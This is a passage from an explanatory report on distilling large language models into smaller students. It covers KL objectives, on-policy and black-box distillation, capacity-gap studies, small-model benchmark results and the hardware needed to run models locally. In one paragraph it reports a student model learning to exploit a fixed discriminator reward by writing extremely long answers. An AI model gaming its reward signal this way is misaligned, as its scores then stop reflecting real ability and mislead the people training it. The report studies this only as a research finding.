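Both are zero when the models agree exactly. They matter when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose a problem has two good methods, algebra and a diagram, and one bad method. The teacher uses each good method about half the time. One possible student spreads its choices across all three methods, and another nearly always uses algebra.

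| | Algebra | Diagram | Bad method | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student that spreads its choices | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that favours algebra | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The first student scores better on forward KL, because the second almost never uses a method that the teacher uses half the time. The second scores better on reverse KL, because the first uses the bad method in 30% of its attempts. For a small model that needs one reliable way to solve a problem, the second student is better.

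This kind of training may make a student's output less varied. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that reverse KL reduced the diversity of students' output and gave unstable training signals where the teacher itself was uncertain, so they added forward KL to correct this. But Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that distilled students also solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that they still tried different approaches.

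### Compute and accuracy

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it usually gives one reward for the whole attempt. If a 5,000-token solution ends in a wrong answer, the reward doesn't indicate where the error occurred. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each of the 5,000 tokens.

Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models in two phases. The students first learned from larger models' written output. They then wrote their own attempts, and training adjusted their next-token probabilities to match those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter student, Alibaba compared the second phase with using reinforcement learning in its place.

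| Training of the 8-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on both tests with a tenth of the computing. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the figures leave out the computing used to train the teachers.

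Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment to compare on-policy distillation with more copying. Its student, also an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved 60% of the AIME problems after training on 400,000 written solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about two million solutions and 9 times as much computing as on-policy distillation, or 30 times as much if someone had to generate the solutions first. Nobody trained that two-million-solution model, so these ratios assume the earlier trend would continue.

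In another test, the company trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation reached the same AIME score in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. Again, distillation needed the finished model as its teacher. Based on this pattern, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using single rewards on a model that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-level scores to compress that behaviour into another model.

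This method may need very few problems. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation with a single calculus problem, which the student attempted 5,120 times, the student roughly matched its teacher's AIME score. If a provider offered the probabilities that the method needs, it would miss this kind of training by looking for customers who send huge sets of different questions.

In 2026, developers also used on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used reinforcement learning to train one copy in mathematics, one in following instructions and one in software engineering. All three copies then served as teachers for the original. On a scale where 0 is the original's level and 1 is the specialists', on-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all three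 subjects at once scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' written solutions scored 0.82.

Nearly all of the advantage over fine-tuning came from software engineering, where the student solved 50.4% of the test problems with on-policy distillation and 45.8% with fine-tuning. The two methods were close in mathematics, and fine-tuning was slightly better at following instructions. This fits the argument about compounding errors, because software tasks involve many steps that depend on one another, but one experiment isn't enough to confirm it.

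The same method works on a much larger scale. Xiaomi used it on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and the student slightly outscored its teachers on several tests. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, distillation raised the student's score from 42.5 to 45.4, still below the best teacher's 51.7 (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek also merged its specialist models this way, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Xiaomi used a version of the method again for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In these cases the company owned both the teachers and the student.

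A weaker teacher can still improve a stronger student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on the AIME. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%. When the researchers instead scored each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed the teacher's probability for it, rather than by comparing the teacher with the student, the student reached 63.1%.

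With the same teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that got a similar result by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same model, using 32 A100s for at least a week. That is roughly 32 chip-hours compared with more than 5,000, not counting the reinforcement learning on the small teacher. The method needs the teacher's probabilities from before and after its reinforcement learning, which anyone can compute if both versions are open-weight.

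### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher that scores higher does not always improve the student more. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student with two different teachers, the 7-billion-parameter R1 student and a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter student that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The larger teacher scored slightly higher on mathematics, but training with it brought no improvement. Training with the smaller teacher closed over 80% of the gap between that teacher and the student. Li and colleagues argue that the two R1 students had learned much the same thing from the same examples, so the smaller one had little left to learn from the larger.

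They also found that a teacher works better if it reasons similarly to the student, which they measured by how often the two models' most likely next tokens match. When the models were too different, first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions gave much better results. On-policy distillation therefore often begins with fine-tuning on the teacher's text, as it did for Qwen3.

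Ma and colleagues found that training was stable when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, and they consider this shared origin critical. Anyone distilling another company's model will usually have a student that came from a different starting model.

On-policy distillation also works less well on long traces. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through its attempts. The teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after the student's first 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. By then the teacher was continuing from text it would never have written, so its scores were probably less useful as well. Training worked best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. On-policy distillation is meant to help with errors that build up over long traces, but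 the teacher's scores are least reliable on those traces.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way the teacher's scores can mislead training. When a student starts repeating itself, each repeated token is easy to predict, so the teacher gives it a high probability and training may fail to penalise the loop. The models can also split text into tokens differently. The marker that opens a reasoning trace may be three tokens for the student and three different ones for the teacher, so the student gets a bad score for a correct marker. Ignoring such markers raised one student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7, compared with the teacher's 56.0.

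*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that answers can grow longer and longer when the student and teacher use different tokens to end a text. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), one student's scores improved modestly while its answers became longer and more repetitive, and another student's scores fell.

Even perfect scoring would measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether it solves the task. A strong teacher may give high scores to a clever method that the student can't finish. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave more weight to the teacher's scores when they matched the outcome, such as a high score for a token in a solution that turned out to be right. Compared with the standard method, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for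 a 4-billion-parameter one.

### Teachers that return only text

The methods described so far need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide. Researchers call a teacher behind such an API a black box, and since 2025 they have found several ways to train a student on its own attempts without those probabilities.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student got a higher reward when the discriminator rated its answer as more like the teacher's. The discriminator improved along with the student. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing extremely long answers.

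The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which replied to 200,000 ordinary chat requests. GPT-4o graded the results. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the replies and 52.1 with the discriminator, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. These differences are small, and we can't learn much about reasoning from a test on which the student nearly matched GPT-5-Chat before training.

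Another approach uses the teacher as a grader. In the simplest form, the student writes several attempts, the teacher scores each one, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards. The training data doesn't have to include any solutions written by the teacher. Alibaba did something similar when it trained Qwen3's larger models, using an older Qwen model to score answers against a reference.

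A single mark doesn't show what was wrong with an attempt, so in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the teacher write a marking scheme. For each problem, the teacher writes four solutions and the student makes eight attempts. The teacher compares them and lists 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It checks every attempt against each criterion without being told who wrote the attempt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the attempt meets.

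In one example, the student had to find a whole number satisfying an equation that had no solution. One attempt did most of the algebra correctly but missed the general proof, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The attempts scored 0.77 and 0.23 under the marking scheme, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 when each was given a single overall mark.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether text alone could compete with token probabilities. They used an open-weight teacher, so both were available, and tested every method on the same 4-billion-parameter student and problems.

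| Method | What it used from the teacher | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | – | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | Text | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Token probabilities | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| Marking schemes | Text | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| Teacher | – | 76.3 | 56.5 |

The marking schemes beat the token probabilities by 13 points on average. They also matched the standard method's best AIME score with 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400. This is probably because the marks followed correctness more closely. Given one right and one wrong attempt chosen at random, the marking schemes ranked the right one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's token probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Token probabilities aren't always this misleading, since Li and colleagues got about 74%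 with a measure that also uses the student's own probabilities.

Some of the gains may have come from restoring an ability the student already had. The student was Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off, and Alibaba had already distilled reasoning into that model. When Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, simple marks raised the same student's AIME score from 24.2% to 62.5%, and marking schemes raised it to 65.0%. The discriminator method reached only 27.5%.

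A student can also turn the teacher's text into token-level scores itself. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a copy of the student the teacher's reasoning trace for a problem. The copy then scores the attempts of the ordinary student, which hasn't seen the trace. Both are the same model, so they split text into tokens the same way. The developer can collect the traces beforehand, and the researchers report improvements with closed API teachers too.

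Finally, the teacher can write the training tasks. A developer could ask it for new programming problems with test cases, then train the student on them with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the answers. The student would never see the teacher's solutions. This is only useful if the problems are solvable and the tests are correct, and the student still has to find the solutions itself, which is the part of reinforcement learning that takes the most compute.

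### What each method needs from the teacher

| Access to the teacher | Methods it allows | Does training need the teacher throughout? | Still possible if the provider returns only text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Matching probabilities for every possible token; copying internal signals such as attention | Yes, on the developer's own machines | No |
| Token probabilities for text the student wrote | Standard on-policy distillation; Feng and colleagues' before-and-after method | Yes | No |
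| Text | Fine-tuning on solutions; discriminators; self-scoring with the teacher's traces; tasks written by the teacher | No, the developer can collect the text first | Yes |
| Text and grades | Marking schemes | Yes | Yes |
| Grades only | Reinforcement learning with the teacher's marks as rewards | Yes | Yes |

A provider that withholds token probabilities therefore blocks the standard method, which has the best record in industry, but leaves at least five others available. Partial access may not help a developer much. Some APIs list probabilities for the few likeliest tokens at each point in the teacher's own reply, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Even a provider that scored the student's text might list only the tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probability. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains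 that forward KL can work from such a list, while reverse KL needs the tokens to which the student gives high probability, some of which may not be on the list.

The third column matters to a provider that relies on closing accounts. A ban can't stop a developer from training on saved solutions, but it would interrupt one who uses the teacher as a grader and has to keep sending it new attempts. The provider would also see a long series of requests to mark answers to the same problems, although businesses that use a model to grade essays or check other software's output may send similar requests.

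## How much reasoning survives in a small model

By late 2026, the best small open-weight models scored close to much larger ones on many established tests of mathematics, science and programming. They did far worse on newer tests, many of which involve long tasks, and they contained less factual knowledge. It is harder to say how much of their ability came from a teacher model, because developers don't always disclose how they trained a model.

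### Narrow gaps and wide ones

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team published the scores below, which compare it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.2 | 91.3 |
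| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole software project from a description | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 30.8 | 40.0 |

The lead over Opus on SWE-bench Pro may not be real, because Alibaba corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used the officially reported score for Opus. The other scores look plausible. In *Qwen3.8 27B*, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks itself, reports 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both are higher than Alibaba's figures.

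Small models have little room left to improve on school mathematics competitions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Open-Weight Frontier (May 2026)* reports that the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 94.1% on the 2026 AIME. Frontier developers now report results on much harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a research-oriented benchmark. The AIME can't show how far a small model is from that level, because 94.1% is already close to the maximum score.

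Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3.8 27B on several pairs of related tests, one older and one newer, and the small model's results look very different on the newer ones.

| Kind of task | Older test | Score | Newer test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 1.1 | 34.2 | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 14.9 |
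| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 33.9 | HLE-Diamond | 15.3 |
| Reasoning over long documents | AA-LCR v1.1 | 82.0 | MLCR-AA (medical) | 22.8 |

The newer tests are probably harder for every model, so lower scores on them can't show a gap without a frontier model's scores for comparison. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, including the first three newer ones in the table, into an Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the index. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and has since replaced with a newer version, scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. If the nine tests counted equally, the 37-point gap would add up to 333 points across them. No test can contribute more than 100, so Astra would have to be ahead on at least four.

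The gap had seemed much smaller in August, when Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tying with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and coming within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). Its score later fell to 20 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. In April, on an earlier version of the index, Qwen3.5 27B had scored 42 and the best proprietary models 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

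A small model might look better on older tests for at least two reasons. Strong models get similar scores near the top of an easy test, which hides the differences between them. Developers also know the older tests well and may have trained their models on similar problems. We can't separate these explanations using the scores.

Long tasks are the clearest weakness of small models, although the results vary. Qwen3.8 27B completed 0.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research at the command line, but 48.2% of the tasks in AutomationBench-AA, which covers work in business software. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using earlier Qwen models of about this size in a small software company. The models did useful work, but Ellis couldn't trust them unsupervised because they made things up and got stuck in endless loops,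 especially when compressed to fit a consumer graphics card. This is one user's experience, but it fits how small errors build up over long tasks.

The small model also has to generate a lot of text to reach its scores. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 on the index instead of 20. At its highest setting, it wrote 128 million tokens over the whole index, about 12 times as many as GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting, which scored 43. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It took 21 minutes and 22,276 reasoning tokens to produce a drawing that was itself 3,223 tokens long.

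Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17.3% of the questions correctly and about 24% incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer the rest. In April, Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B roughly matched versions of GPT-5 on the overall index, but not on recall. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports scores of −42 and −45 for the two small models on a recall index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, compared with −10 for GPT-5.

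By the same subtraction, Qwen3.8 27B would score about −6. A model can raise this score by declining to answer more often, so it doesn't measure knowledge alone. A small model has fewer parameters to store facts in, and this is probably the limit that distillation helps least with. A user can partly get around it by giving the model documents or a search tool.

### Which small models had a teacher

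Alibaba describes the training of Qwen3.8 27B only as "Pre-training & Post-training" and names no teacher. It may have distilled the model from the larger Qwen3.8-Max, as it distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones in 2025, but that is a guess, so the model's scores can't be attributed to distillation. DeepSeek's R1 students and the smaller Qwen3 models are better evidence because their developers described the teachers and the training.

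Some models are distilled only in part. Thinking Machines Lab trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling is too large to include in a comparison of small models, but a small model could easily have a similar history.

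The best small models show roughly how much reasoning fits into 30 billion parameters, regardless of how they were trained, and the amount is still growing. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 76.2% for a 397-billion-parameter model from the previous Qwen generation. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, K2 Horizon 7B ranks slightly above Gemma 4 31B, which has over four times as many parameters. A student's size therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what it can learn. To measure what the teacher contributes, we need experiments that change the teacher and keep the student the same.

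### When a stronger teacher teaches less

A very strong teacher may solve problems in ways that a small student can't follow, which researchers call the capacity gap. In 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues reported a "small model learnability gap". According to Luo and colleagues' summary of that work, small models didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers, and sometimes learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning.

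The experiments used problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. One comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters as teachers. The other used two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one that wrote short solutions and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, that wrote long ones. The students trained only on problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, which separates the effect of how each teacher writes from the effect of which problems it can solve.

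Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reused the earlier work's data and code with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also measured each student's score before distillation, which the earlier work had left out. On five mathematics tests, most students scored lower after training, whichever teacher they had, so the original comparison had mostly shown which teacher lowered scores less.

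This is surprising given the large gains of the R1 students and s1. The students here were chat models already well trained in mathematics, and MATH problems are much easier than the ones chosen for s1, so the traces may have added little. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they found that students whose weights changed less also lost less. They also re-examined an earlier remedy for the capacity gap and found that it seemed to work largely because its settings changed the weights less often.

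For a more realistic test, they looked for tasks the students couldn't already do. They started with the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include sorting words, closing brackets in the right order and keeping track of shuffled objects. They kept 15 on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Each student was smaller than its teacher and trained on all of that teacher's correct solutions, including those to problems the other teacher got wrong.

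A result counted as a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students than the stronger one at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students.

| Teachers compared | Tasks on which distillation reliably helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion and 72 billion parameters | 11 of 15 | 8 |
| Short and long solutions, both 32 billion | 10 of 15 | 2 |

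Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap exists but doesn't consistently decide the outcome. They found a gap on eight of 11 tasks, but most of these results come from single training runs and small test sets. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no gap appeared consistently across the repeats.

Where one teacher was much better than the other, as in sorting words and closing brackets, its students did at least as well as the other's. The stronger teachers helped mainly by solving more problems, which provided more examples. When the researchers put the old filter back, most of that advantage disappeared. A developer therefore has reason to try both teachers if they are similar, but should usually take the stronger if it is much better. Either way, the developer has to test the student before and after training, or it may pay for traces that make the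 student worse.

### Reasoning or imitation

A student might also learn the teacher's writing style without its ability to solve problems. Reasoning traces are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which are easy to copy. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for this style in the weights of students with only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

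They made their teachers by blending the weights of two related models, one that wrote long reasoning traces and one that gave short answers. By varying the proportions, they got six teachers, ranging from one that always reasoned at length to one that never did. They did this with three pairs of models and trained three students on each teacher's solutions. For each pair, all the students trained on solutions to the same problems, so only the style of the solutions differed.

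Kim and colleagues left each student's original weights unchanged and stored the changes from training in a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter can change each layer's computation in only 16 independent directions, which makes adapters easy to compare. Adapters from students whose teachers still reasoned at length shared about five to eight of these directions. When the researchers removed the shared part, words such as "wait" and "recheck" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier frequency. When they added the shared part at double strength to a student trained on short answers, the student began to write such words but rarely finished a solution.

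These students learned to write like a reasoning model but did not get better at mathematics. In 41 of the 54 teacher-student combinations, the trained student scored below its untrained version, and no edit to the adapters raised average accuracy above the untrained level.

The experiment was a hard case for distillation because the students were tiny and the training problems didn't require long traces, since the short-answer teacher could solve them too. It's also less certain where the habit is located than the main result suggests, because in several combinations removing random directions of the same total strength worked nearly as well. Larger students clearly do learn more than a style. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved over half the AIME problems, which it couldn't have done just by copying habits such as writing "wait".

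In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can use part of a teacher's reasoning. They took 1,000 verified correct solutions, showed a model the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had it finish the solution four times from each point. They call the share of correct endings "prefix recovery".

| Model size | Average recovery | "Robust" solutions | "Fragile" solutions |
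|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0 | 94.0 | 48.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | 91.9 | 99.1 | 84.8 |

The smallest model was used to identify the fragile solutions, so it was likely to show the widest gap between the two groups. Even so, the larger model finished most of the solutions that the smaller one could not. A correct solution may therefore contain steps that a 4-billion-parameter model can continue from but a 0.6-billion-parameter model often can't, which gives the capacity gap a more concrete meaning.

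Prefix recovery doesn't prove that the model understood the steps it was shown. A model that could solve the whole problem without help would pass, and one that fails to find the first step without help may still do well after seeing a quarter of the solution.

The same researchers then tested how training carries over to less familiar problems. They trained each student to match a slightly larger teacher's probabilities on school-level word problems, then tested it on 581 competition problems. They also trained students this way on simple programming tasks and tested them on 164 problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test.

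| Student | Teacher | Change on competition mathematics (points) | Change on HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The smallest student solved 25 more competition problems than before, so some of what it learned from word problems was useful on much harder ones. The larger students gained little or nothing in mathematics, although the 4-billion-parameter one had started at only 48% and had room to improve. The word problems may have been too easy to teach it anything. The HumanEval changes are small in absolute terms, ranging from one to six more problems solved.

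Luo and colleagues found some transfer from mathematics to science. Students trained on R1's mathematics solutions with the failed steps removed also generally did better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, than students trained on solutions that kept those steps. But Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one kind of task can make a model forget more general skills, and that a test in the trained subject would not detect this.

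These experiments would separate reasoning from recall more cleanly if they changed one condition of a familiar problem so that the remembered method gave a wrong answer. For example, if the five apples in the earlier puzzle came with a discount on only the first three, a student model that had memorised the pattern would still divide the price by five. The drop on newer benchmarks also helps distinguish reasoning from recall, but it is weaker evidence because the newer problems are also harder.

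### New abilities or better use of old ones

A teacher model's reasoning traces are largely a product of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether that training teaches a model new ways to solve problems or mainly makes it use what it learned in pre-training more reliably.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge the teacher gained in pre-training, a student with similar pre-training can catch up from a small number of examples, as the s1 and LIMO results suggest. If it adds new methods, the student has to learn them from the teacher's traces, and a thousand examples may not contain enough of them.

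One way to test whether a model can already solve a problem is to give it many attempts, since a model with the ability should succeed occasionally even if it usually fails. Alibaba did this when it compared training methods for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Reinforcement learning raised the student's single-attempt score on the AIME, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. On-policy distillation raised that share to 93.3%.

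This fits the view that the student became more reliable through reinforcement learning but learned something new from the teacher. However, the AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem. Alibaba had also trained this student on a teacher's solutions beforehand, which may have left less for it to discover through reinforcement learning.

A small model may also fail to discover on its own what it can learn from a teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved much less from reinforcement learning than from training on R1's solutions. Those solutions therefore contained something the smaller model hadn't found by itself, but the result doesn't settle whether R1 had gained new abilities or had only learned to use abilities its much larger base model already had.

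Studies of what happens inside the models also reach different conclusions. Kim and colleagues cite one that found distillation can implant new mechanisms in a student, and another that found it can repurpose directions the student already had. Both findings may be right, but for different students. The practical limit is similar in either case, since a student needs enough capacity and background knowledge to use the traces.

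### Judging a teacher by its student

Much of a student's high score may come from ability it had before distillation, though people sometimes treat the score as a measure of the teacher. The Qwen model behind s1, for example, could already reach over half of s1's AIME score before it was trained on Gemini's traces. A student can even outperform its teacher, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash did on several tests.

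A low score is also inconclusive. We can infer very little about how good a 72-billion-parameter teacher was from the students that got worse after training on its solutions. They may have been too small to learn from those solutions, or they may have lost earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

Similar scores also don't show that one model learned from another. Qwen3.8 27B comes within about two points of Claude Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, but two developers can reach that level independently by training for the same kinds of test. Establishing that a model had a particular teacher requires other evidence, such as the developer's own account or the provider's records of who sent which requests. This matters in the dispute over how much Chinese models learned from American ones. A similar score on one test doesn't mean that the smaller model has the larger one's factual knowledge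 or can finish the same long tasks, either.

The best way to measure a teacher's contribution is to train two copies of the same student, one with the teacher's text and one without, and test both on problems published after training. DeepSeek came close to this with its two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained on R1's solutions scored about 26 points higher on the AIME than the version trained with reinforcement learning alone. The AIME problems were already public, though, so Qwen's pre-training data could have included some of them.

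## Running the student locally, and the effect on paid API access

A student competes with a paid API only if people can run it on hardware they own or can rent cheaply. Small students run on machines that many people already have. Many leading open-weight models are far too big for those machines, but independent hosts run them on servers and sell access, usually for much less than the frontier companies charge.

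### What fits on which machine

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if it can hold all the weights in fast memory. The weights take up

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can round them to 4 bits. This rounding, called quantisation, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

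| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What can run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One good consumer graphics card, or a laptop with plenty of memory |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | A server with several data-centre processors |

At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model still fits on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes, but the 27-billion-parameter one needs an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor or a computer with an unusual amount of memory. R1 at 16 bits needs more memory than two servers with eight such processors each can provide. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all of them have to be in memory because the selection changes from token to token. The 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model that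 Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched in August would need about 850 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

The model also needs working memory for the text so far. At each layer, it stores numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them when it writes the next one. Suppose a model of about 30 billion parameters has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. That comes to 262,144 bytes per token (64 × 2,048 × 2), so a trace of 32,768 tokens, the most that DeepSeek allowed its students, would take 8.6 gigabytes. Some newer designs store much less.

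Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. With a 27-billion-parameter model loaded at 4 bits, it would have room for about 70,000 tokens by the same arithmetic. That is enough for a long reasoning trace but may not be enough for an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agent requests on the platform in October averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like human users.

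Memory speed matters as well as size, because the computer has to read the weights again for each new token. The RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes a second, which limits a 13.5-gigabyte model to about 130 tokens a second for one user. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could generate about seven. At that speed, the 22,276 reasoning tokens that Qwen3.8 27B generated before drawing Willison's pelican would take about 50 minutes.

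*The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter post about running models at home, gives 128 gigabytes of memory as the limit for a single consumer machine and describes enthusiasts linking several machines to get past it. Three such machines would together have 384 gigabytes, just enough to run R1 at 4 bits. Most people who want a model of that size will find it easier to pay a hosting service.

### How far home hardware trails the frontier

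The research group Epoch AI estimates that someone with a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which cost under $2,500, can run models that match the best available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared open-weight models small enough for one card, up to about 40 billion parameters, with the strongest models of any size. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the comparison used two sets of exam-style questions (GPQA and MMLU), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

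One example in Epoch's data comes from the Intelligence Index, in the version then in use. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52, and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, in a version from late July 2025, scored 53. The small model therefore took just under eight months to catch up.

The data run only to August 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover the models of 2026. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer. The choice of test also matters a lot. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model at 65, the highest of the 74 models it ranks. "Six to twelve months" fairly describes how quickly small models catch up on established tests, but nobody has shown that it holds for long tasks.

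### What a million tokens costs

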